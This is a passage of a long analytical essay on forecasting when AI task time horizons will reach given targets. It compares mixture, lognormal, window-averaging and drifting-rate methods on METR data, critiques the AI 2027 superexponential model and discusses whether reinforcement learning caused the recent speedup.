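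The combined forecast has a median of 24 July 2027, but the chance of reaching the target between mid-May and the end of 2027 is only about 2%, so a government that knew only the median would prepare for one of the least likely periods.

The median is also sensitive to the weight given to the recent scenario. A modest increase in that weight, from 40% to 60%, moves the median 13 months earlier, from April 2028 to March 2027, though the two peaks stay where they were. A published forecast should therefore give both peaks and the weight, or at least a wide range of percentiles.

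Adding uncertainty within each scenario fills the gap between the two peaks. For two bell curves with equal weights and equal spread, the peaks merge once the standard deviation is more than half the distance between their means. Here, the standard deviation in each scenario would have to be almost nine months.

The mean horizon is also misleading, because under exponential growth the fastest scenario contributes most of it, even when the forecaster thinks that scenario is unlikely. At the end of 2027, the horizon is about 80 hours in the long-run scenario and 2,150 in the recent one. The mean is about 1,100 hours, of which the recent scenario contributes 96%. If the recent scenario's weight falls to 10%, it still contributes three quarters of the mean.

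A mixture makes most sense when the two rates have different causes. For example, reinforcement learning might keep scaling, or it might run into the limits of the computing budget. The weight on the recent rate should then be the chance that it will last through the forecast period, which can be much lower than the chance that the trend changed in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* states that growth reached roughly tenfold a year, but predicts that those limits will slow it in 2026 or 2027. Someone who agrees might be nearly certain that the trend changed and still put most of the weight on the long-run rate.

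The main weakness of using two scenarios is that they rarely cover all the plausible futures. Growth rates between the two get no weight, even though the rate fitted to models since 2023 falls in that range.

Forecasters can also mix different shapes of growth. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast* for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They considered exponential growth, superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and subexponential growth in which each takes 10% more. Lifland gave these weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, respectively, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

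If the first doubling takes 132 days, these three shapes reach 167 hours in September 2027, May 2027 and February 2028. The differences grow quickly for more distant targets. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029.

Lifland explained his weights in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He thought growth should probably be superexponential, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. But he saw little empirical support for it and knew others disagreed, so he gave it about the same weight as exponential growth. The fit to past data had little influence on these weights. In the group's later model, he put about 90% on superexponential growth.

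### One rate drawn from a distribution

A forecaster who thinks the true rate could lie anywhere between the two trends can draw it from a continuous distribution. The usual choice is a lognormal, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a median doubling time m and an 80% interval from a to b.
2. Compute the spread, s = ln(b/a) / 2.56.
3. In each simulation run, draw a random number z from a standard bell curve, set D = m × e^(s × z), and compute the date from D.

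In the example, suppose the median is 132 days and the 80% interval runs from 88.6 to 196.5 days, which makes s about 0.31. The median date is then September 2027, with an 80% interval from February 2027 to July 2028. The chance that the target arrives between mid-May and the end of 2027 is more than 40%, compared with 2% in the mixture.

Both methods give equal weight to the same two growth rates, but the distribution treats rates between them as likely, while the mixture treats them as unlikely. The distribution suits someone who thinks there is one true rate and that the few measurements of it are noisy. Epoch AI's estimate that horizons grew 40% faster after the break, much less than the recent fit implies, supports that view. The mixture suits someone who thinks the speedup will either persist or end.

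With a lognormal, the median doubling time converts directly into the median growth rate, so a median of 132 days per doubling is also a median of 2.77 doublings a year. The mean horizon, however, is infinite at every future date, because very short doubling times, though rare, produce enormous horizons. In a simulation, the mean keeps jumping as more runs are added, so only the median and other percentiles are usable.

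#### The AI 2027 forecast and its successor

Lifland and Jurkovic used this method to estimate the doubling time itself, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. They started from METR's figures at the time: seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 on. They also considered SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, on which the doubling time since late 2023 was 2.5 months. They thought the longer trends were the most robust, but the latest ones were faster.

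Their median is faster than the first three midpoints between seven and 3.5 months (5.3, 4.9 and 4.7 months). The SWE-bench figure may explain the difference. Their interval is also wider than the one in the example above, and includes both growth faster than METR's 2024 trend and growth slower than its long-run trend.

In December 2025, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues published a successor, the AI Futures Model. Lifland's median estimate of the current doubling time was now 5.5 months. At that rate, the time horizon in the example would reach 167 hours in March 2028, four months earlier than at the long-run rate and 13 months later than at the recent rate.

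Kokotajlo doubted that the fast rate would last. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including some that nobody expects to grow superexponentially, so he thought the speedup more likely came from the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning since 2024 than from the start of runaway growth. He thought companies couldn't keep scaling it that fast, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average, perhaps right away, though he still thought the speedup could be an early sign of runaway growth.

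The model's forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. With exponential growth and Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the forecast is that AI takes over all of a leading company's coding in 2034. Changing the doubling time to about four months moves that date to 2030.

A commenter on the model's launch objected that its authors hadn't considered whether the acceleration was temporary. He argued that the labs were ramping up methods from very low baselines, and that these methods would be much more expensive to scale later. He also noted that growth in the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, so AI-assisted research couldn't be the cause.

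Lifland replied that his uncertainty about the current doubling time basically covered this possibility, and that his median was already slower than the recent trend. He agreed that AI was barely speeding up research, by a factor of 1.1 at his median settings. He doubted that most of the recent gains came from using more inference compute, but said he would choose a longer doubling time if he thought they did.

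His reply works for any one target, but less well for the path as a whole. Suppose the doubling time stays at 88.6 days for a year and then returns to 196.5. The forecast then reaches 167 hours in 532 days, as it would with a constant doubling time of 107 days, and 2,000 hours in 1,236 days, as it would with a constant 145. A wide distribution of constant doubling times includes both 107 and 145, but no single draw from it can match both dates. A constant rate between the two would therefore put near targets too late and distant ones too early.

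The AI Futures Model avoids part of this problem because growth in its simulations can depart from the starting rate, for instance when investment in compute slows. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon revised the 5.5-month starting rate, with Kokotajlo cutting his median to 4 months and Lifland cutting his to 4.5.

#### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra describes combining the two rates by adjusting a trend forecast. She started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. The long-run trend gave a forecast of just under 20 hours, which she raised to a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

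Converting these figures into doubling times shows how far she moved. There are 402 days between the release of Opus 4.5 and the end of 2026:

| Cotra's forecast | Horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 245 days |
| Median | 24 hours | 174 days |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 132 days |

On a logarithmic scale, 24 hours is only about a fifth of the way from 20 hours to the nearly 50 hours that a four-month doubling time would have given. Her forecast also implies less than a one-in-five chance that the horizon would grow that fast, although METR had suggested in 2025 that it might already be doing so.

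On the ECI, she instead carried the recent rate forward almost unchanged. The best score was 154 and had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year when Planned Obsolescence published her median forecast of 169 for the end of the year. At four to five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 15 points corresponds to 3 to 3.75 doublings, or a horizon of 39 to 65 hours. Her median ECI forecast therefore implied a time horizon near or above her 80th percentile for that measure. The conversion is rough, but anyone who forecasts both measures can use it as a quick check.

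### Averaging over estimation windows

Economists face a similar problem when a relationship they have been measuring suddenly changes. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that keeping some data from before the break often improves the forecast. The old data bias the forecast towards a rate that no longer holds, but they also reduce the noise in the estimate. If the break is small enough, the reduction in noise outweighs the bias.

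The trade-off has a simple formula when a quantity grows in steps, each equal to a constant rate plus random noise. Suppose the rate changed k steps ago, and the forecaster averages growth over the last n steps, where n is at least k. If λ is the size of the change divided by the standard deviation of the noise, Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give the expected squared error of a forecast one step ahead as

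1 + (λ × (n − k)/n)² + 1/n

in units of the variance of the noise. The 1 is the noise in the next step, which no method can remove. The middle term is the squared bias from the old data, and 1/n is the error from estimating the rate with few steps. It follows that using all n steps is better than using only the last k if λ² is less than n/(k × (n − k)).

Pesaran and Timmermann found that data from before a break help more when the break is small, when few observations have come after it, and when the noise has increased since. For time horizons, there are clearly few observations after the break, and the noise has probably increased because the best models are the hardest to measure. The size of the break is in dispute. Growth is 2.2 times as fast in the recent fit as in the long-run fit, but Epoch AI estimated the change at 40%.

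A rough calculation shows how much this dispute matters. Assume that a new record comes every two months, that 16 steps are available of which six came after the break, and that the noise in each step is half a doubling. The noise figure is a guess. λ is then about 0.75 for the larger change and 0.25 for the smaller one. The table gives the last two terms of the formula, the part of the error that depends on the method:

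| Data used | No break | Growth 40% faster | Growth 2.2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 6 steps only | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| All 16 steps | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Average over windows of 4 to 16 steps | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

If the break is small, the forecaster should use the whole record, and if it is large, only the recent part. The method in the last row doesn't require knowing the size of the break or its date, which is very uncertain for both time horizons and the ECI. It takes the plain average of forecasts made from the last four steps, the last five, and so on up to the whole record. This comes close to the better of the other two methods when the break is small and slightly beats both when it is large.

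Errors in the estimated growth rate matter more for distant forecasts. Ten steps ahead, the variance from random noise is ten times as large as it is one step ahead, but the squared error from a wrong growth rate is 100 times as large.

Pesaran and Pick found the same pattern with 100 observations. Averaging over windows raised forecast error by at most about 1% of the noise variance when there was no break, and lowered it by roughly a third of the noise variance when the break was as large as the noise. Compared with the common practice of estimating the break date and using only later data, averaging was more accurate for breaks up to three quarters of the size of the noise, but less accurate when the two were equal. On weekly returns from 20 stock index futures, averaging had the lowest error overall, though many of the differences weren't statistically significant.

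In the worked example, averaging the growth rates from METR's three fits gives 2.92 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 125 days. Starting from 320 minutes, the horizon reaches 167 hours in August 2027. A simpler version, which Pesaran and Pick credit to Clark and McCracken, averages just two forecasts, one from the whole record and one from a recent window. That gives a doubling time of 122 days and reaches 167 hours in July 2027, the same as averaging the two growth rates directly. Both averages favour recent data without discarding the rest, because models released since 2024 appear in every window and so count for more than older ones.

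The method needs some care with so few AI models. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window with at least two to three times as many data points as parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so it needs at least four to six models, and the seven from 2024 and 2025 in Kwa and colleagues' original record only just meet that minimum. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* found that when each value in a series depends on the previous one, the best window also depends on the direction of the break. All these results assume that no further break happens during the forecast period, but many AI forecasters expect one.

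#### Weighting by predictive accuracy

A forecaster can give more weight to the windows that have predicted best instead of averaging them equally. One way is to hold back the latest observations, test each window's fit on them, and weight each forecast in proportion to 1 divided by its average squared error. If the long-run fit missed by one doubling each time and the recent fit by half a doubling, the weights would be 20% and 80%. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest picking the single best window when a break is large and clear, and combining several when the break is small.

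Another rule weights each model in proportion to e^(−BIC/2), using the BIC values from the test for a break. Epoch AI's Bayes factor of 5.7 for the ECI gives a weight of 85% to a break and 15% to a straight line. With these weights, the growth rates in the example give a doubling time of 97 days and a date in March 2027.

That date is less well founded than it looks. The 85% measures how much better a line with a break fits past ECI scores, but the calculation implicitly uses it as a forecast that the fastest rate for time horizons will continue. The calculation also leaves out the forecaster's prior belief about a break.

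Small differences in fit can also produce extreme weights. The four curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fit about equally well, but their scores differ by up to six points on a logarithmic scale, so converting the scores directly into weights would favour the best curve over the worst by about 400 to one. The scores measure how well each curve predicts held-out results within the existing record, and don't test its predictions years beyond that record. In a worked example, the author gives two of the accelerating curves equal weight because he has no preference between them.

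Epoch AI tested predictions up to six months ahead, which is a better basis for weights, though the tests did not identify a single best accelerating curve. Weighting fits by accuracy is most useful for ruling out clearly poor ones, such as one straight line through all the years of a series that has visibly changed direction. When fits perform about equally well, equal weights are safer.

### A growth rate that drifts

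The other three methods usually fix a rate at the start of each forecast. In the fourth, the rate is itself a quantity that changes from one period to the next:

log2 H(t+1) = log2 H(t) + g(t)

g(t+1) = g_L + φ × (g(t) − g_L) + a random change

Here g is the growth rate in doublings per period, g_L is its long-run level, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of any departure from g_L that carries over into the next period. Unusually fast growth fades back toward g_L if φ is below 1, but if φ equals 1, the growth rate follows a random walk and has no tendency to return to g_L.

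Ignoring the random changes, a fading speedup has an exact path. If g_R is the recent rate and a fraction of the extra growth disappears such that half is gone after time h, then

log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + g_L × t + (g_R − g_L) × (h/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

With the rates from the example, the date depends on the half-life as follows:

| Half-life of the extra growth | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|
| 6 months | October 2027 |
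| 1 year | June 2027 |
| 2 years | April 2027 |

A speedup that fades still leaves a permanent gain. With a half-life of one year, it eventually adds 3.3 doublings to the long-run trend, which brings distant targets forward by about 21 months. With a constant middle rate, the lead over the long-run trend keeps growing. The fading path is at first ahead of a path with a constant 132-day doubling time, but both reach 2,000 hours in December 2028, and the fading path then falls behind.

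Standard damped-trend methods, common in business forecasting, are the special case in which g_L is zero, so growth eventually stops. That would be a strong assumption for AI, because with the recent rate and a one-year half-life, the horizon could never exceed about 330 hours. Damping towards the long-run rate instead assumes only that the extra growth since 2024 was unusual.

Random changes in the growth rate make distant forecasts much less certain. Suppose the rate varies randomly with no tendency to return to an average, and its standard deviation after one year is s doublings per year. The standard deviation of log2 H after t years is then s × √(t³/3). For s = 1, this is about 0.6 doublings after one year and 3 doublings after three years, or a factor of eight in either direction. If the rate were constant but unknown, the standard deviation of log2 H would grow only in proportion to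 time.

This method can represent a temporary speedup, which a constant rate can't, and it doesn't force the forecaster to choose between two fixed scenarios. But the record contains very little evidence about its settings. By METR's fits, there has been one clear change, of about 2.3 doublings a year over roughly six years, which would suggest an s of about 0.9. An estimate from one change could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. There is even less evidence about φ, because nobody has yet seen a speedup in time horizons fade.

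The growth rate may also change in jumps. Kokotajlo raised the possibility of giving each year some chance of a new paradigm that changes the slope, as reasoning models may have done. A jump could make growth faster or slower, so a forecaster who allows only for the recent speedup to fade is assuming there won't be another breakthrough.

Lifland prefers to explain changes in the rate rather than treat them as random. He told AXRP that he extrapolates horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time, because investment in chips and the number of researchers can't keep growing at their present pace, while AI that automates research could speed progress up. Estimating the half-life then means estimating how long companies can keep increasing these inputs, and there is more evidence about that than a single change in the trend provides.

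## Using intermediate trends in a sensitivity analysis

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on one set of weights can rerun the forecast under many assumptions and show how far the date moves each time. The simplest version compares the long-run trend with the recent one. In the running example, which starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, the long-run trend reaches the 167-hour target in July 2028 and the recent trend reaches it in February 2027. Suppose a company can have its security ready by the end of 2027. It will be in time if the long-run trend holds and almost a year late if the recent one does, but the two dates alone don't show how fast growth between those trends would have to be for the company to be late.

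The company can calculate that point directly:

break-even doubling time = time until the deadline / doublings needed

Dividing 767 days by 4.97 doublings gives a doubling time of 154 days. The company then only has to judge whether the doubling time will average more or less than that. This is still hard to judge, because the average between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 was 151 days.

Two constant rates also leave out every path on which the rate itself changes, such as a fast start that fades.

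### Four kinds of intermediate trend

In the formulas below, g_L and g_R are the long-run and recent growth rates in doublings per year, and t is the time in years since the starting model. Each formula gives log2(H/H0), the number of doublings since then.

| Trend | Doublings after time t | What the forecaster varies |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to a middle window | t/D_W | Where the window starts |
| Fixed middle rate | (w × g_R + (1 − w) × g_L) × t | w, from 0 to 1 |
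| Fast rate that fades evenly over time T | g_R × t − (g_R − g_L) × t²/(2T) up to T, then g_L × t + (g_R − g_L) × T/2 | T |
| One-off jump, then the old slope | J + g_L × t once the jump has happened | J and its date |

For a middle window, D_W comes from an ordinary straight-line fit. If y is the base-2 logarithm of each model's horizon and x its release date,

D_W = Σ(x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)

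where the bars mark averages over the models in the window. The 130.8-day fit to models since 2023 from METR (2026) is one example. Narrower windows give unstable results. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Kwa and colleagues had got 143 days from models released in 2024. The two figures for 2024 are far enough apart to move the 167-hour date by seven months.

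The fixed middle rate looks like the weighted forecasts described earlier, but here w is a parameter, not a probability, and the forecaster varies it from 0 to 1 to see how the date changes.

Using a fading rate requires assuming how long the fade takes. With METR's fitted doubling times of 88.6 and 196.5 days, an even fade puts the 167-hour target in December 2027 if it takes one year, June 2027 if it takes two, and April 2027 if it takes three. An even fade over time T produces the same permanent gain as the previous section's smooth fade with a half-life of about T/2.9.

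When reasoning models arrived, the ECI jumped by nearly five points, which corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Today's horizon already includes that gain, so someone who thinks the recent surge was mostly a jump that is now over should set J to zero and continue at the old slope from today's level. Another jump of the same size would bring every later target forward by one long-run doubling time, or six and a half months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data, gets a smaller error than with an exponential, and argues that the forecast then depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The smaller error is weak evidence that growth is levelling off, because the paper measures it on the same data it used to fit the curve.

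Growth could also keep speeding up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path on which AI takes over more and more of AI research, so that the growth rate climbs from its human-only level and settles at a much higher one. The fading formula can also represent a steady climb, if the second rate is higher than the first. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is a reason to include such a path, since progress at one leading company may already be faster than the recent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for that speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.)

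### A return to seven-month doublings

The January 2026 post that forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 contains a simple example of a fade. It uses a recent doubling time of 3.5 months, halfway between three months for models from 2025 alone and four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together. It then assumes that the doubling time lengthens during 2026 and returns to seven months by the end of the year.

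Two years of 3.5-month doublings amount to 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old pace. The extra 3.4 doublings in 2024 and 2025 leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, which puts AI two years ahead of that trend. If the growth rate falls evenly to the old pace over the course of 2026, that year adds another 0.86 doublings to the lead, bringing it close to 20-fold.

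The author expects growth to return to its old rate, which would not bring horizons back to the old trend line. If horizons were ten times above that line, they would have to stop growing for two years to return to it.

The table shows the fade, starting from Opus 4.5 and keeping the 3.5-month doubling time until the end of 2025. The growth rate, measured in doublings per year, then falls linearly.

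| Quarter of 2026 | Doubling time at mid-quarter | Doublings in the quarter | Horizon at end of quarter | With 7-month doublings throughout | With 3.5-month doublings throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.7 months | 0.80 | 12 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Second | 4.3 months | 0.70 | 19 hours | 11 hours | 22 hours |
| Third | 5.1 months | 0.59 | 29 hours | 15 hours | 41 hours |
| Fourth | 6.2 months | 0.48 | 41 hours | 20 hours | 74 hours |

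From there, seven-month doublings reach 167 hours in March 2028. That is seven months earlier than if the old pace had applied since Opus 4.5, and ten months later than if the fast pace had continued.

The slowdown is hard to detect while it happens. By the end of 2026 the growth rate has halved, but the horizon is still more than half of what uninterrupted fast growth would have produced. That gap is smaller than the measurement error on a single model's horizon.

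### Changing one assumption at a time

The forecaster starts from a base case, which should be a forecast they would defend. The base case here assumes a starting value of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 130.8 days, a target of 167 hours and a 50% success rate, which together give September 2027. The forecaster then changes each assumption in turn, restoring it before changing the next.

| Assumption | Values tried | Dates | Difference |
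|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 88.6 to 196.5 days | February 2027 to July 2028 | 18 months |
| Starting horizon | 729 to 170 minutes | April 2027 to January 2028 | 9 months |
| Shape | Each doubling 10% shorter to 10% longer than the last | May 2027 to January 2028 | 9 months |
| Success rate | 50% to 80% | September 2027 to July 2028 | 10 months |
| Target | 40 to 2,000 hours | December 2026 to December 2028 | 24 months |

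The first three rows describe things the forecaster doesn't know. The last two are choices about which question to answer. It makes no sense to average over those choices, because a forecast that blends 50% and 80% success, for example, doesn't answer either question.

The values in each row should reflect how wrong the assumption could plausibly be. The starting horizon is uncertain mainly because there are few long tasks. METR (2026) tried eleven alternatives to its usual success curve, and reasonable choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, or two and a half months of growth at the base-case rate. The selection of tasks often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human completion times widens the intervals by another 14%.

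The forecast also depends on which model the extrapolation starts from. In March 2026, Cotra guessed that time horizons on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 3.5 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives almost exactly 100 hours by then, but starting from Opus 4.5 at the same rate gives only 74 hours.

For the success rate, the logistic curve provides a conversion. Raising the required rate from 50% to p delays the target by

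log2(p/(1 − p)) / β doublings

where β is the steepness of the curve. At 80% this is 2/β, or 2.3 doublings if 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% ones. A single value of β for all models is a reasonable assumption, since METR found that a shared slope predicted performance on held-out tasks better than separate slopes did. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the two horizons also grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

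*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates two meanings of "80% success": success on a task of average difficulty for its length, and success on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second is harder to achieve, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. On the paper's straight-line path, AI reaches an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 by the first definition and October 2030 by the second.

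### Changing several assumptions together

The next table combines six trends with three starting points, two targets and two success rates, because testing each assumption separately can't show how they interact. The starting point is 320 minutes and the success rate is 50% unless the column heading gives another value.

| Trend after November 2025 | 167 hours, from 170 minutes | 167 hours, from 320 minutes | 167 hours, from 729 minutes | 167 hours at 80% success | 2,000 hours |
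|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | Jan 2029 | Jul 2028 | Dec 2027 | Oct 2029 | Jul 2030 |
| One extra doubling from a jump, then long-run rate | Jul 2028 | Jan 2028 | May 2027 | Apr 2029 | Dec 2029 |
| Rate since 2023 | Jan 2028 | Sep 2027 | Apr 2027 | Jul 2028 | Dec 2028 |
| Recent rate, fading over two years | Nov 2027 | Jun 2027 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2028 | Apr 2029 |
| Recent rate | Apr 2027 | Feb 2027 | Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 | Dec 2027 |
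| Recent rate, doubling over two years | Jan 2027 | Nov 2026 | Sep 2026 | Mar 2027 | May 2027 |

Some of these dates have already passed. That doesn't rule out the trends behind them, because METR's 2026 tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The fading path reaches 167 hours three months earlier than the fit since 2023, but 2,000 hours four months later. Compared with the constant recent rate, the fade delays the 50% target by about four months and the 80% target by eleven, because AI reaches the 80% target later, when growth is slower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found the same pattern with a different model, in which horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth. A forecaster who applies the 50% delay to the 80% target will underestimate the delay at 80%.

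Accelerating curves have the opposite effect. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, requiring 80% success on a random task delays the one-month horizon by 25 months on the straight-line path and 14 months on the quadratic one. For the 125-year horizon, the delays are 25 and 12 months, respectively.

The newest model's horizon and the recent growth rate have to change together because both depend on the same measurement. If the horizon is too high, the growth rate probably is too. With Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and an 88-day doubling time, the 167-hour target is 334 days away. Correcting the horizon for noisy human times and public tasks lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes, which adds 103 days if the doubling time stays at 88 days. The same correction lengthens the doubling time since GPT-4o to 106 days, which alone would add 68 days. Making both changes adds 192 days, more than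 the sum of their separate effects.

When the errors are independent, a simulation that draws all the inputs at once usually gives a narrower range than adding up the separate differences. With the lognormal distribution of doubling times from the previous section, the 80% interval for the date runs from February 2027 to July 2028. Adding METR's uncertainty about the starting horizon widens it only to January 2027 to August 2028. The uncertainty about the rate has a much larger effect than the starting horizon, even though the starting horizon looked important on its own.

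A published sensitivity analysis should include the base case, the table of dates, the combined interval, and a list of everything the simulation held fixed, because without that list readers will mistake a narrow interval for a confident forecast.

### METR's 2025 analysis

Kwa and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis for month-long tasks in 2025. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, multiplied the human times by random factors, and tried ten combinations of statistical settings. For each source of error they made 10,000 random changes to the data, refitted the trend and extended it to 167 hours. The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (The paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end.)

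The interval is narrow because it measures uncertainty about one constant slope, which past data determine fairly precisely. Each run assumes that the slope then stays the same until AI reaches the target. Kwa and colleagues warned that the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which they thought accounted for most of their uncertainty.

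The choice of trend affects the forecast much more than the kinds of error METR included. When METR used only models from 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027, before the main interval begins. By comparison, METR later found a mistake in one of its statistical settings, and fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which delays the forecast by two months at the long-run rate.

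The drifting growth rate from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the missing uncertainty. With the spread implied by the one clear change so far, the standard deviation after four years is about four doublings, or 29 months of progress at the seven-month pace. That spread could easily be too high, since it is based on a single change, but even half of it would produce an 80% interval about three years wide, before allowing for any gap between the tests and real work.

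### When the assumed curve outweighs the data

The AI 2027 timelines model by Lifland and Jurkovic varied many more inputs, but its superexponential curve always made each doubling time 10% shorter than the last. In June 2025, a computational physicist published a long critique of the model that focused mainly on this curve.

If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take

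D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months (D) and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r), the total time stays below 45 months, however many doublings are needed. The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of a month and a half. The model reaches that threshold in 29 months. If it started from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it would still reach the threshold in just under 45 months. Constant 4.5-month doublings from the same 15-nanosecond start would take 17 years.

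These figures leave out the model's separate boost from AI-assisted research. One reader ran the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got a median of 2035, with the single most likely date in 2026. The starting horizon is the model's main input from METR's measurements, so a forecast that barely changes with it must depend mostly on other parts of the model.

The critic also found that the assumed curve, extended backwards, didn't match past horizons. He fitted two faster-than-exponential curves of his own to METR's data, each with three parameters. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

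Lifland and his colleagues accepted part of this. They found a bug in how the model calculated research speedups. Fixing it made the accelerating curve match the past much better and the exponential curve match it worse. Corrections prompted by this critic and another, along with a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland also treated the 10% figure as uncertain in a revised version.

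They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They agreed that the recent speedup was weak evidence for it and relied on conceptual arguments instead. One was that AI will eventually have an infinite horizon. Another was that long tasks depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over between long tasks more easily than specialised knowledge does. They also argued that refusing to model the question is no better, since people have to make decisions that depend on the answer.

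On the nanosecond example, they replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. With r at 0.9, halving the horizon would lengthen a 4.5-month doubling time to five months. That adjustment makes sense for an imaginary world with much weaker AI, but not for ordinary measurement error, which shifts all the horizons by a similar factor and leaves the observed doubling time unchanged. Either way, the forecast depends on r, and the past record provides little evidence about r. In the group's later model, changing r from its default of 0.92 to 1 moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

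The same effect appears in the running example with a distant target. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5 and using 50% success for simplicity, the dates are:

| First doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | August 2027 | October 2028 | December 2030 |
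| 130.8 days | June 2028 | February 2030 | June 2033 |
| 196.5 days | September 2029 | April 2032 | March 2037 |

Moving down a column multiplies the wait by 2.2, the ratio of the long-run doubling time to the recent one, and moving across a row multiplies it by 2.9. For the 167-hour target, moving across a row would multiply the wait by only 1.5. The two effects are equal at about nine doublings, or a horizon of roughly 2,700 hours. Measuring the present rate well improves the forecast most for nearer targets. The shape of the curve matters more beyond that point, and the shape depends on what is driving the growth and how long it can last.

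## How much room post-training compute has to grow

The best-known reason to expect the recent speedup to fade is that reinforcement learning can't keep growing as fast as it did when it took only a tiny share of training compute. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds 9% to a model's total training compute. The next tenfold increase, to parity with pre-training, adds 82%, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. If the early growth caused the speedup, progress should fall back towards the long-run trend once reinforcement learning can no longer grow tenfold with so little added to the total.

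In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that reinforcement learning was at an early stage, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that such increases were possible only because they started from a very low base, and that further increases of this kind will soon be impractical.

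### Whether reinforcement learning caused the speedup

The release of reasoning models matches the timing of the speedup only roughly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, but the estimated break in the ECI is in April of that year, and so is one of the two estimates for time horizons. Some models that answer without long written reasoning also lie on the faster line. Part of the mismatch may come from fitting a hinged line to a sudden jump. Developers may also have used reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released reasoning models. Some people suspected this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering for a model without long reasoning. Companies haven't published when they started, so outsiders can't check.

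Comparing models with similar pre-training avoids the problem of dates. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, although GPT-4.5 did better in pre-training. Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But if a point on Anthropic's version is worth about as much as a point on the ECI itself, a ten-point gap is more than a year of progress at the pace before the break.

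OpenAI's releases support the same conclusion. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, post-training alone produced 18 months of gains at the company that set most of the records in that period.

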